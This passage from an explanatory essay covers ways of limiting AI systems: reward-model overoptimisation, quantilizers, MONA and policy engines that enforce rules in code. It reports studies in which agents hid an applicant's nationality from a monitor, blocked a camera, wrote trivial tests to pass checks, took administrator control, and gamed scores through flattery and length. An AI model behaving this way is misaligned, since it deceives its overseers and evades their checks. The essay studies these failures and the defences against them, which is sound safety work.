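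Something similar happened with OpenAI's announced solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. In one step, the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function. The closest Lean result is weaker because it needs five, and the code proves it in a different way. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks that the Lean code does reflect a solution, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

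Readers can rely on the code to check whether the theorem is true, provided that it states the theorem correctly, but because of this gap they can't rely on it when borrowing a step from the paper. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no general procedure can guarantee a faithful translation of mathematical prose into Lean, so they advise sending the written proofs through ordinary peer review.

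A proof can also be correct without people being able to follow it. Infobae cites Melissa Lee, a professor at Monash University, whose colleague could not understand the paper about one of their own favourite problems. This is Yudkowsky's old complaint about explanations, but a lack of understanding does less harm in mathematics, because a checked result is true whether or not anyone understands it.

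### Where else a checker exists

Few fields outside mathematics have a checker like Lean. Software with an exact specification comes closest, and Lean's website lists a meeting on using the language to verify programs. Solutions to some puzzles are also easy to check. A short solution to a Rubik's Cube, for example, is hard to find, but anyone can check it by making the moves.

Ordinary software tests are a much weaker check than a proof. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 quintillion possible inputs, and a thousand tests cover almost none of them, so a program can pass every test and still fail on another input. A proof covers all the inputs, but only for the property written in the specification. If the specification requires a sorting program to return a list in order but doesn't require it to keep the entries, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

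Outside such fields, checking a result requires experiments or experts, and both take time and money. Even research mathematics loses its advantage without a formal proof. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), on its attempts at ten research problems, OpenAI writes that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. For a company's strategy or a new law, there may be no agreed statement to check. The case for unrestricted search in mathematics therefore applies to a few parts of engineering, but only weakly to most of the work people want general agents to do.

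### Why a narrow skill can need broad training

Where no checker exists, a developer may want to limit the system itself. Drexler's later version of the services view does this by fitting a general model to a bounded job, but the model keeps its other abilities. A system with only the abilities its job requires would be safer. Michaud and colleagues, including Tegmark, who argues for tool AI, studied two obstacles to building such a system.

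The obstacle to training a narrow system from scratch is that some skills build on others. An experiment tested this with an artificial task in which each example is a string of ones and zeros. In each of four simple versions, the right answer depends on whether a different set of four bits, out of 64, contains an odd number of ones. The network must learn which four bits matter. A hard version uses all 16 of those bits together.

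On the hard version, a network that has found 15 of the 16 bits still does no better than chance, because the last bit can always flip the answer. There are also about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits from 64, compared with about 635,000 ways to choose four. When Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on the hard version alone, none had learned it after 2 billion examples. When they mixed in the simple versions, 27 of 40 learned it, most within about 200 million examples. The researchers suggest that the networks first worked out the answer for each group of four bits and then combined the four answers.

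So a developer would have failed by training only on the task of interest, but would usually have succeeded by training more broadly. The same may be true of language models. A model that has to find faults in medical software might learn faster if it first picks up arithmetic, English and ordinary programming. But Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived and don't know how strong the effect is in real work. AlphaFold succeeded without broad training, which suggests that the effect varies a lot.

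### Cutting a narrow model out of a general one

A developer could train a network broadly and remove the unwanted skills afterwards, which would be easy if each skill had its own neurons. *Pruning* deletes the parts of the network that matter least to the wanted task, and a little more training usually follows to repair the damage. *Distillation* trains a new, smaller network to imitate the large one's outputs on that task.

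In the artificial task, Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two separate families of skills, then tried to keep the hard skill from one family while deleting the hard skill from the other. They pruned each network as far as they could without losing the skill they wanted. Some of the unwanted skill often came back after brief retraining, because the two skills shared neurons. The amount of overlap varied between networks trained on the same task.

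The researchers had more success with a different method. Before pruning, they trained the network further on only the wanted skill, with a penalty that pushes the weights of whole neurons to zero. They then could not recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning, so in this case they had made a general network narrow.

They also compared the methods on more realistic tasks. For recognising handwritten even digits, pruning reached 97 per cent accuracy with smaller networks and less data than distillation or training from scratch. For predicting text in Python code, pruning a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, was again more efficient than the alternatives. But after a little more training, deleting components at random worked about as well as deleting the ones that seemed least useful for Python. This suggests that the model has no distinct set of Python neurons to keep, which would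 make its skills harder to separate.

Michaud and colleagues did not measure what the pruned language models could still do outside Python. Their experiment therefore shows how to make a model smaller, which saves money, but not that the smaller model has lost the skills a safety engineer would want removed. They end by asking whether a general model is a large collection of separate skills or relies on a single method of reasoning that it applies everywhere, a question that more engineering may not settle. If the skills are separate, developers should in principle be able to extract a few of them, but if the model relies on a single method, a narrow version may have to be weaker.

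### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A more modest aim is to keep a model general but remove its knowledge of one dangerous subject. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) did this by filtering out training text that could help someone make biological weapons. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training. The resulting models, with 6.9 billion weights, did poorly on proxy tests of this knowledge.

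The harder test was whether someone could train the missing knowledge back into the filtered models. Anyone who downloads an open model can train it further, and safeguards that developers add after the initial training tend to be easy to remove this way. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of training meant to restore the knowledge, using 300 million tokens (roughly, pieces of words) of relevant text. That is more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added afterwards withstood.

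Filtering did not stop a model from using dangerous information that a user placed in the prompt. This is a serious gap for agents, because an agent with a search engine can fetch the filtered pages itself. *Deep Ignorance* found that safeguards added after training could help, so the two approaches work better together.

Filtering also requires someone to specify the subject to be removed. Biological weapons have a recognisable vocabulary, so a developer can find most of the relevant pages. Planning, persuading people and getting around obstacles are harder to filter out because they have no distinct vocabulary and appear in novels, business advice and bug reports. A model without these skills would also be of little use for long projects. A filter might have reduced the hacking skill of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but not the persistence they also relied on.

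### When narrow training has broad effects

Developers more often specialise a general model by *fine-tuning* it, or training it further on examples of one job. This is cheap, but it can also change how the model behaves on other tasks. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without warning the user. Some of the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code.

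Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule for a narrow task that causes broad damage, looking for runs in which the model learned the task equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no strong examples. They also compared the network's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, and the change on training questions overlapped moderately to strongly with the change on unrelated ones. That would explain why the damage spreads, since the training seems to push the whole network in a similar direction whatever the question. This fits what Michaud and colleagues found about skills that share neurons.

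The damage varies by question. Zhang and colleagues could partly predict how badly the fine-tuned model would behave on a question from the original model's internal activity on that question. A developer might use such predictions to decide which questions to test first.

Both studies used examples of bad behaviour, so they don't show that fine-tuning on honest, competent work does similar harm. But developers don't always know what their examples contain. OpenAI unintentionally rewarded its internal model for going out of bounds because some tasks were flawed. A bank that fine-tunes a general model on thousands of old letters to borrowers may not notice that some conceal a fee. It would then need to test the model on much more than mortgages. A small program trained only on repayment schedules might also learn to conceal fees, but it would have far less other behaviour for this to affect.

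## Limiting how hard and how far ahead a system optimises

It is hard to remove skills from a general system, and most useful work needs some planning. A developer can instead leave the skills in place and limit how hard the system searches for a high score, or how far ahead training rewards it for planning. These designs all address the same problem, which is that a strong search finds the mistakes in whatever scores its plans or answers.

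### Searching for the evaluator's mistakes

In 2022, Alexander Turner described how considering more plans makes a planner more likely to choose one that its evaluator misjudges. Suppose that one plan in a million gets an enormous score only because of such an error. A planner that considers three random plans has a 3 in a million chance of finding one of these plans. A planner that considers ten million will almost certainly find one and choose it, because no correctly judged plan scores as high. This is an extreme case of the *optimiser's curse*, in which the option with the highest estimate tends to be overestimated.

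Turner mainly criticises designs in which one part of a system proposes plans, another grades them, and the proposer optimises only for a high grade. If the designers want diamonds, the grader estimates how many diamonds each plan would produce. The proposer then optimises for high estimates rather than for diamonds, so a plan that confuses the grader works as well as a plan for a diamond factory. A smarter grader helps only if it stays ahead of a proposer that is also getting smarter and has information about how the grader works. Turner doubts that the grader would stay ahead, even for a goal as simple as planting flowers.

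Turner illustrates the alternative with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would rate as working hard. At first, both versions of the boy study. But as the second becomes cleverer, he learns what distorts his mother's ratings. For instance, she has a crush on the gym teacher, so she gives higher ratings to plans that involve spending time near him. The first boy wouldn't use this discovery, because misleading his mother wouldn't make him work any harder. Turner concludes that the harm comes from making the score the goal, not from planning itself. People plan too, but they usually compare a few options and don't search for the one that would fool them most.

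Rohin Shah objected that considering only two or three plans moves the question to how those plans were generated. Someone who thinks of three promising ways to cure a disease has in effect ruled out a huge number of useless ones. The process that ruled them out is also a kind of search, and its criteria for what looks promising can also be wrong.

Turner accepts that most of the work lies in generating the plans, but argues that a system able to think about its own thinking would steer that work away from plans likely to fool it. An agent that wants diamonds can predict that searching every imaginable plan would turn up one that fools it, and that being fooled would yield no diamonds, so it would choose another way to think.

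This answer depends on how good the agent is at recognising dangerous lines of thought. A commenter pointed out that people already reflect on their thinking, yet still fall for scams and invent destructive ideologies. Turner attributed most such cases to other people who design ideas to win converts. The commenter replied that many of the ideologies came from people sincerely trying to answer hard questions, and that an AI as capable as a society might have to search as widely as one.

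The agent also has to learn its values, and training can teach it the wrong ones. If a trainer mistakes a picture of diamonds for real diamonds and rewards the agent for holding it in front of a camera, the agent may learn to value pictures. Under Turner's alternative, the evaluator wouldn't have to judge every plan the finished system might invent, but would still have to judge correctly what happens in training.

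### How quality rises and then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect of optimising against an imperfect evaluator, using language models from OpenAI's GPT-3 series. Because human judgements are expensive, the researchers used a "gold" model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They had it compare pairs of answers and trained smaller *proxy* models to predict the results. They could then optimise answers against a proxy and use the gold model to check whether the answers had really improved.

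In the simplest method, *best-of-n*, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. A larger n means stronger optimisation. The researchers measured how far the chosen answers had moved from the model's usual ones by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is the average logarithm of how much more likely each answer has become. Its unit is the *nat* when the logarithm is natural. For best-of-n,

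KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

At n = 100 the formula gives 4.6 − 0.99, or about 3.6 nats. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) treats the formula as an upper bound because the true distance can be smaller, for example when a model often repeats the same answer.

If d is the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that true quality follows

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α measures the initial gain and β the damage from optimising further. Both depend on the proxy. The table shows the result for invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.3.

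| Answers to choose from | Distance from the base model | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 nats | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 nats | 0.76 |
| 43 | 2.8 nats | 0.83, the peak |
| 100 | 3.6 nats | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 nats | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 nats | 0.16 |

The proxy score never falls along the way, so a developer who watches only that score sees steady progress. Gao and colleagues chose their formula using data up to n = 1,000 and found that it still predicted the gold score well up to n = 60,000.

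The researchers think the fall comes mainly from features that stop tracking quality when taken to extremes. For example, if longer answers were always better in the proxy's training data, the proxy will keep giving longer answers higher scores even when they are tediously long. Random errors in the proxy would not be enough to explain the fall. Suppose the proxy's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance. An answer that scores 4 points above average will then be 2 points better than average, on average. The score overstates the difference, but higher-scoring answers are still better on average.

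They also tried reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself. Quality again rose and then fell, but the model moved much further from its starting point for the same gain. Distance in nats is therefore a poor way to compare how hard different methods optimise.

Developers often add a *KL penalty*, which subtracts more from the reward the further the model moves from its starting point. In these experiments, the penalty acted much like stopping training early. At any given distance, true quality was about the same with or without it, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings. A penalty can therefore prevent over-optimisation, but developers need to know the distance at which true quality peaks, and without the gold model they have to ask people to judge quality.

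The gold model was only a stand-in, so the experiments leave out any gap between what people prefer in a comparison and what they want. The language models were also too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, the behaviour that concerns Turner most. Gao and colleagues expect their formulas might not hold for models that can.

### What later measurements found

*Direct alignment algorithms* train a language model on people's preferences without a separate reward model, but they do not seem to avoid overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that quality, as judged by GPT-4, still follows the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning. Correcting for answer length did not stop the decline in quality and may have made it worse. This fits *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey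 that treats long answers, flattery and invented reasoning as complementary ways to raise a score, so that blocking one leaves the others available.

More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. They varied the number of comparisons, M, used to train the proxy and found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

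√min(log M, K),

where K is the distance the model may move, in nats. Beyond about log M nats, further optimisation brings no benefit and risks harm. The largest dataset had 300,000 comparisons and the smallest 600. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, those 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by only about 40 per cent.

The evidence for that exact curve is weaker than the evidence for slow growth. With the smallest proxy and error-free labels, the square-root formula explained 99.2 per cent of the variation and a plain logarithm explained 99.0 per cent. With noisy labels, the logarithm did slightly better for that proxy. Under either formula, a developer can't expect twice as many comparisons to make an evaluator safe against much stronger optimisation.

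Quality can also fall early in training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) follows a language model during reinforcement learning on legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50 to 33 per cent. By the end of training, accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions had fallen by 43 percentage points, and the model's answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

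At step 45 the recorded distance from the original model was only about 0.007 nats. This may be an average per token, which training programs often record, whereas Gao and colleagues measured whole answers. If so, a 300-token answer would be about 2 nats away, and the low figure would not by itself show that a small distance is unsafe. The result is still a warning that a poor enough proxy may have no useful peak, because true quality starts to fall as soon as the optimisation begins to work.

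These studies all concern answers to questions, but Aouad and colleagues expect the problem to be worse for long-running agents. They cite a 2026 theoretical paper by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in which an agent that optimises for outcomes over a large enough range of possibilities performs catastrophically with high probability. An agent chooses among far more possibilities than a chatbot does, so it has more ways to find a mistake in its evaluator.

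### Choosing from the best few per cent

A *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015, limits the search without requiring anyone to know where quality peaks. It starts from a *base process* people already trust to some extent, such as the suggestions of a competent employee. The evaluator ranks every action the base process might take, and the quantilizer picks at random from the best fraction q, weighting each action by how likely the base process was to take it. If q = 0.01, it picks from the best 1 per cent.

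Each action in that fraction becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and every other action becomes impossible. So nothing becomes more than 1/q times as likely, and

expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from the base process.

Suppose the base process causes a disaster once in a million tries. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer causes a disaster at most once in 10,000 tries. It reaches that limit only if the evaluator puts every disastrous action in the top 1 per cent. A system that always takes the highest-scoring action has no such limit.

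The guarantee holds however bad the evaluator is, but the same multiplication also limits the benefits. With q = 0.01, a result that the base process reaches once in a billion tries comes up at most once in 10 million. To get it reliably, q must be one in a billion. The limit on the probability of disaster is then 1,000, which rules nothing out because no probability can exceed 1.

| Fraction q | Rarest result it can reliably reach | Limit on the chance of disaster |
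|---|---|---|
| 1 (copies the base process) | One the base process always reaches | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.0001 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.000001 | 1 in 1,000,000 | None |
| 0.000000001 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | None |

The table shows the tradeoff between usefulness and control. If the base process reaches the wanted result with probability g and causes the disaster with probability h, the guaranteed upper limit on the chance of disaster for a quantilizer that reliably gets the result can't be lower than h/g. The guarantee is therefore useful only when the base process succeeds much more often than it causes disaster.

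This ratio of harmful to good plans also determined whether inspecting plans would work. If harmful plans are a thousand times as common as good ones, as in the pessimistic version of Wentworth's list, a quantilizer offers no protection on a hard problem. If the base process mostly proposes ordinary human plans, it may offer a lot. Turner raises a similar objection, asking what the base process would be and how anyone would choose q. He doubts that any value of q would give mostly plans that produce real diamonds if the quantilizer drew from all possible plans with equal probability.

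Long tasks weaken the guarantee further. Suppose an agent applies q = 0.01 separately to each of three successive actions. A particular sequence can then become a million times (100 × 100 × 100) as likely as under the base process, so the guarantee no longer protects against a one-in-a-million disaster. Ranking complete plans instead would keep the multiplier at 100, but Soares argued that it may be impossible to write out a complete plan for an unpredictable project.

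### When staying close to a base model fails

In training, developers usually keep a model near its starting point with a KL penalty. This gives a weaker guarantee than a quantilizer because the KL divergence is an average. Best-of-100 makes no answer more than 100 times as likely, so it raises a one-in-a-million harm to at most one in 10,000. But another model at the same distance of 3.6 nats could cause that harm 30 per cent of the time, provided that it otherwise behaved just like the base model. Its distance would be

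0.3 × ln(0.3 / 0.000001) + 0.7 × ln 0.7 ≈ 3.5 nats.

A penalty on the average allows a large change in one of a model's rare behaviours if the rest of its behaviour stays the same. Gao and colleagues make the general point that a small, well-aimed change can considerably alter what a model does within a tight limit on KL divergence.

In 2024, Michael Cohen and colleagues, including Bengio, identified a further problem, which lies in the base model. People may trust a careful person, but the base model only predicts what such a person would do. In an unfamiliar situation, a good predictor is uncertain, so it gives some probability to actions the person would never take.

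For example, suppose a trusted accountant would send the company's money to an unknown account once in a billion times. An accurate model of her assigns about that probability on an ordinary day, so an agent that makes the transfer certain diverges from the model by 20.7 nats. Now suppose the agent first fills the ledger with meaningless symbols. The model was trained on no examples of the accountant dealing with anything like this, and might give the transfer a probability of 1 in 50. Making it certain now adds only 3.9 nats of divergence. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has the same problem, because it gives no protection against an action with a base rate of 1 in 50. The agent's behaviour is still fairly close to the model's but very different from the accountant's, although filling the ledger with symbols may itself add to the divergence from the model.

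Cohen and colleagues support the argument with a proof about idealised predictors. They also trained a language model by reinforcement learning and found some evidence that the problem could arise in practice. They acknowledge, however, that systems at the time were too weak to show the failure exactly as the theory describes it. Their alternative, which also remains theoretical, restricts the agent more when plausible models of the trusted person disagree. That should help with the accountant's garbled ledger, but it would make the agent less useful whenever the work is new.

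### Rewarding the step and ignoring the result

Another way to weaken optimisation is to limit how far ahead training makes a system look. Farquhar, Varma, Shah (senior author) and colleagues (2025) describe one such method from Google DeepMind in *MONA*, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval.

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action partly for what follows from it. If an agent disables a camera at step 3 and this earns a large reward at step 20, training makes disabling the camera more likely. Under MONA, the reward for a step is

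immediate reward + the overseer's approval of that step.

When rewarding a step, the overseer, who may be a person or another model, considers how useful it seems for the rest of the task. Later events don't change the reward for a step the agent has already taken. The agent can still learn to make long-term plans, but only the kind that seem sensible to the overseer in advance.

Bengio's consequence-invariant training also removes rewards for later effects, but a MONA overseer rewards an agent for actions the overseer expects to have good effects. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent has an incentive to influence its current reward and the overseer's current approval, but not later states or rewards. It therefore gains nothing by preparing a trick for later, though it may still gain by making a bad step look good.

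They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks, giving both methods the same rewards.

| Task | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Easy tests, and programs that did badly on better, hidden tests | Lower measured reward, but better programs |
| Remove an applicant's nationality from a loan application, then decide on the loan | Summaries that secretly conveyed nationality | Decisions that did not depend on nationality |
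| Push one block into a hole watched by a camera | Blocked the camera and pushed in two blocks | Pushed in one block |

The programming and loan tasks each had two steps and used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model released in 2024. In the programming task, an evaluator checked whether the tests the agent wrote in its first step were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. The agent could make its second step easier by writing correct but trivial tests. Over ten training runs with each method, agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to do this. Agents trained with MONA also wrote some trivial tests, but the first step got no reward for making the second easier, so such tests didn't become more common during training.

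In the loan task, the researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The agent trained in the ordinary way conveyed nationality through the summary's tone. It wrote that a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 had a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, it wrote that she had "very little disposable income". The monitor rarely penalised these summaries. The agent trained with MONA made decisions about as good as possible without using nationality.

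The agent did hide a signal about nationality from its monitor, but the monitor's penalty may not have caused this. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's score, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the agent still hid it. Farquhar and colleagues think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

In the camera task, a longer horizon changes which behaviour earns the most reward. Each block earns 1 point and each move loses 0.01. If pushing in one block honestly takes 10 moves and using the trick to get two blocks in takes 25 (both move counts are invented), the honest approach scores 0.90 and the trick scores 1.75. An agent that counts all its future reward will therefore choose the trick. An agent that counts only its next move has no reason to push a block towards the camera, because that move loses 0.01 and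 the overseer doesn't approve of it.

### What MONA gives up

MONA will almost always earn less measured reward than ordinary reinforcement learning, because it doesn't try to maximise the total. That may be an improvement when the measure is flawed, as in the programming task, but it is a loss when the measure is exact. In 2016 AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have learned it, since no overseer would have approved it in advance. A developer who uses MONA to look for new drugs might similarly miss a good one because the overseer didn't recognise its promise.

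The method also depends on the overseer not judging steps by their results. In one test, the researchers based approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the agent finished the task. The agent learned to convey nationality to the copy through the tone of its summary, and the hidden discrimination returned. For the same reason, an overseer who checks whether similar steps led to good results, and adjusts approval accordingly, may gradually undo the protection.

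MONA does not prevent tricks that take a single step. A program can pass its tests by listing the expected answers, and a chatbot can flatter its user in one reply. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step the largest unit that the overseer can judge accurately. An agent can hide a long scheme inside a step that covers a month of work, while steps of a single keystroke leave the overseer with an enormous number of judgements, few of which mean much in isolation.

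MONA could address part of what went wrong at OpenAI, where training rewarded an agent for taking administrator control of its computer. Under MONA, the agent would have earned a high reward for that step only if the overseer had approved of it beforehand. But MONA removes only the incentive that comes from training, so a model that had already learned the habit elsewhere, for instance by imitating text, might still take control.

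Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they thought could do only limited harm. They advised developers to monitor for reward hacking first. The breach of Hugging Face gives some reason to doubt that the potential for harm is still limited with the agents of 2026. However, the experiments with language models had only two steps, and the only evidence about longer tasks comes from a simple grid with two blocks. These experiments don't show how much performance an agent would lose on a programming project that lasts for days, or whether an overseer could judge thousands of its steps.

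### Shorter horizons and smaller side effects

MONA is the extreme case of a short horizon. Developers can also choose an intermediate horizon by *discounting* later rewards. If each step reduces the value of a reward by 10 per cent, a reward 50 steps away counts for about half a per cent of its full value. An agent trained this way has little reason to spend 50 steps acquiring resources, but also little reason to begin a 50-step experiment.

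In the camera task, longer horizons made the trick more likely. But when Farquhar and colleagues made the overseer's approval less accurate by adding noise, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the job. Even with a lot of noise, there were some horizons at which the agent could do the job without using the trick. On a real task, developers would have to find that range without knowing in advance what the trick is.

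A short training horizon also doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour. Language models learn to predict one token at a time and still write coherent paragraphs, because they imitate text that people planned.

*Side-effect penalties* restrict what a plan may change along the way. The system maximises

score − λ × side effects,

where λ sets how much the side effects matter. If the softbot's penalty counted the files that nobody could recover afterwards, it would prefer copying the thesis to tape over simply deleting it, even though no one had mentioned the thesis. The penalty covers harms that nobody listed, which the `dont-disturb` constraints could not do.

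The penalty weight λ is hard to set because useful work also changes things. A cure for a common disease would alter hospitals, pensions and the size of the population. If λ is high, the system does nothing, and if λ is low, it accepts serious damage for a good enough score. Turner's version penalises an agent for changing its ability to achieve a range of other goals, which directly discourages gaining power. But any such measure is another evaluator and may have loopholes, as the softbot's tape rule did.

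## Limiting what a system can do without permission

If a side-effect penalty is only one term in a score, a good enough result can outweigh it. A rule enforced by the surrounding software applies no matter how good the result is. Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, argue that some requirements should work this way, so that a helpful answer doesn't make a privacy violation acceptable. The model can stay as general as before, while the software carries out only the proposed actions that the rules allow.

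For example, a company has to read each invoice, compare it with the purchase order and pay the supplier. It can use the same language model for this work in five ways, ordered here from least to most freedom for the model.

| Design | What people can predict | What they can stop | Tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Nothing happens until a clerk acts | Every payment, by not making it | Whatever the clerk has no time to do |
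| Fixed workflow | Which steps run, and in what order | The run, between any two steps | Invoices that need an unforeseen step |
| Agent with a few tools and rules in code | Which actions cannot happen | Forbidden actions automatically, others by removing a tool | Work that needs another tool or an exception to a rule |
| Agent that must ask before risky actions | Which kinds of action will wait for a person | Each risky action in advance, if the person reads the request | Work that can't wait for an answer |
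| Agent with open access | Little beyond the goal | The agent, but not what it has already done | None because of restrictions |

Real products often combine these, for instance by adding an approval step to a workflow.

### From advice to a fixed workflow

In the text-only design, a clerk pastes in an invoice and the model replies that it matches the order. The clerk still makes every payment. If each payment takes five minutes and 300 invoices arrive each month, paying them takes 25 hours of the clerk's time.

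A fixed workflow removes most of that work. The model extracts the supplier, the order number and the amount. Ordinary code then compares them with the order, queues the payment if they agree, and otherwise sends the invoice to the clerk. As in the Agentless pipeline for repairing software, the model doesn't control which step comes next. The company can test the model's one step on 500 old invoices and count the mistakes. If the model reads $1,240 as $12,400, the comparison catches the error. But the workflow has no step for splitting an invoice that covers two orders, so the clerk has to split it.

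CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, has a model write a workflow for each request, so nobody has to program every workflow in advance. It keeps the order of the steps separate from the data they handle, so text in an invoice, for example, cannot add a step. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, who built an alternative, say in *Sapien* (2026) that CaMeL's fixed plans support only single-turn tasks. A request such as "do the tasks on my to-do list" is hard to plan in advance because the steps depend on what the list contains.

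### Counting what an agent might do

An agent that chooses among 20 tools at each of 10 steps has 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion, possible sequences of tool calls. A person who reviewed one per second would need more than 300,000 years. With 4 tools and 3 steps, there are only 4³ = 64 sequences, which a person could review in an afternoon.

Suppose the four tools read an invoice, look up an order, message the clerk and make a payment. Of the 64 possible three-step sequences, with repeats allowed, 37 include a payment. If the agent may pay only after it has read the invoice and looked up the order, only two of those 37 remain, and they differ only in the order of the first two steps. The 27 sequences without a payment are still available.

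The count leaves out the content of each call. If the company has 500 suppliers and the agent can pay any amount up to $10,000, to the cent, the payment tool alone allows 500 million different payments. The count also leaves out how much a single tool can do. An agent with one tool and one step has only one sequence, but if the tool runs any Python program, that sequence could do almost anything. But many of the 10 trillion sequences are harmless, such as reading the same invoice ten times. The count therefore measures how many sequences there are to review, but not how dangerous they are.

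Rules can cover content as well as order. Tiffany and colleagues' policy engine, Sapien, checks each proposed call against a policy. A simplified policy for the request "Pay my Acme invoice" might be:

`list_invoices@inv . pay(vendor="Acme", amount=PREDICATE(matches_invoice))`

The full stop means "then", and `@inv` saves the list of invoices. The last part is code that compares the proposed amount with the saved list. This policy stops the agent from paying before it has read the invoices, paying another supplier or paying an amount it made up. It wouldn't stop a payment if Acme had billed twice for one delivery, because the amount would match an invoice. Someone would have to think of that case and add a check against the order.

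### What rules in code cost

Hong and colleagues examined how many requirements could be enforced with *symbolic guardrails*, which are checks that ordinary code carries out without a model's judgement. They found 126 relevant requirements for an airline agent, an in-car assistant and an assistant for medical records, and judged that code could enforce 93 of them, or 74 per cent. All but five of the 93 needed only simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it.

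The other requirements concerned matters such as tone, invented information and common sense. Under one of them, the airline agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, which code can't easily judge. A developer could instead block compensation until the customer types the exact word "compensation". That is easy to enforce, but many customers with a fair claim would be refused.

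Hong and colleagues then compared agents that had the rules only in their instructions with agents whose software also enforced them.

| Agent and model | Tasks with a violation, instructions only | Tasks solved, instructions only | Tasks solved, rules also in code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
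| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With the rules in code, violations fell to zero by construction, because the study counted only violations that the code blocks. The success rates, which are more informative, rose in every case, although the two airline gains could be due to chance because they are based on only 50 tasks. When the software rejects an action, it reports which rule the action would break. Hong and colleagues suggest that this helps the agent, which can then try something else instead of finishing with the wrong result.

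The medical test also compared general tools with narrower ones. With two general tools for reading and writing records, the agent broke a rule in 39 per cent of tasks and solved 64 per cent. With eight specific tools, it broke a rule in 23 per cent and solved 59 per cent. Adding the rules raised the success rate to 67 per cent, which is not reliably different from the original 64 per cent.

Tiffany and colleagues found that Sapien policies slightly reduced the number of tasks that models completed. On 97 short tasks, each of four models solved between one and five fewer with a policy than without one. On a sample of 20 longer tasks, the four models together succeeded in 43 of 80 runs with a policy and 45 without. The policies also took time to write and check, and the average time on the full set of longer tasks rose from 548 to 679 seconds, about 24 per cent.

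A simple list of permitted tools did worse on the longer tasks, because it allows a tool for every purpose or for none. In one short task, a user asked an agent to carry out a to-do list that had arrived by email. The program that wrote the tool list excluded sending email as too risky, so the agent couldn't send a reply that the to-do list called for. Sapien allowed email, but only to the sender. On the full set of longer tasks, Sapien's policies would have prevented 65 per cent of harmful goals even if someone had hijacked the agent, compared with 32 per cent for the tool lists.

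Rejections help only when there is another way to do the task. On the longer tasks, agents resolved 84 per cent of blocked actions within one retry. On the short ones, agents followed only 31 per cent of rejections with an allowed action, because the policy had usually blocked the action the user wanted. In one case, the policy required the hotel name "London Luxury Hotel", but the database listed it as "London Luxury". Similarly, an invoice policy that requires the name "Acme Limited" could block a correct payment to "Acme Ltd".

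These comparisons leave out some of the ability that agents lose when they are restricted. Tiffany and colleagues removed a tool that runs arbitrary Python code from every agent on the longer tasks, including the supposedly unrestricted one. They say this affected a handful of tasks, which the difference between 43 and 45 doesn't include. Most of Hong and colleagues' comparisons also gave both agents the same specific tools. The results therefore suggest that good rules reduce performance only slightly once a company has decided what the agent is for, but they provide much less evidence about the jobs it can no longer attempt.

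### Why a general assistant is harder to write rules for

The invoice assistant can have a permanent rule against paying unapproved suppliers. A permanent rule works less well for a general assistant, as Tiffany and colleagues show with two requests. The assistant needs to send money when the user asks it to refund whoever sent money last week, but should never send money when asked to summarize the inbox. A rule that forbids payments would prevent the refund, and one that allows them would leave the account exposed while the assistant reads email.

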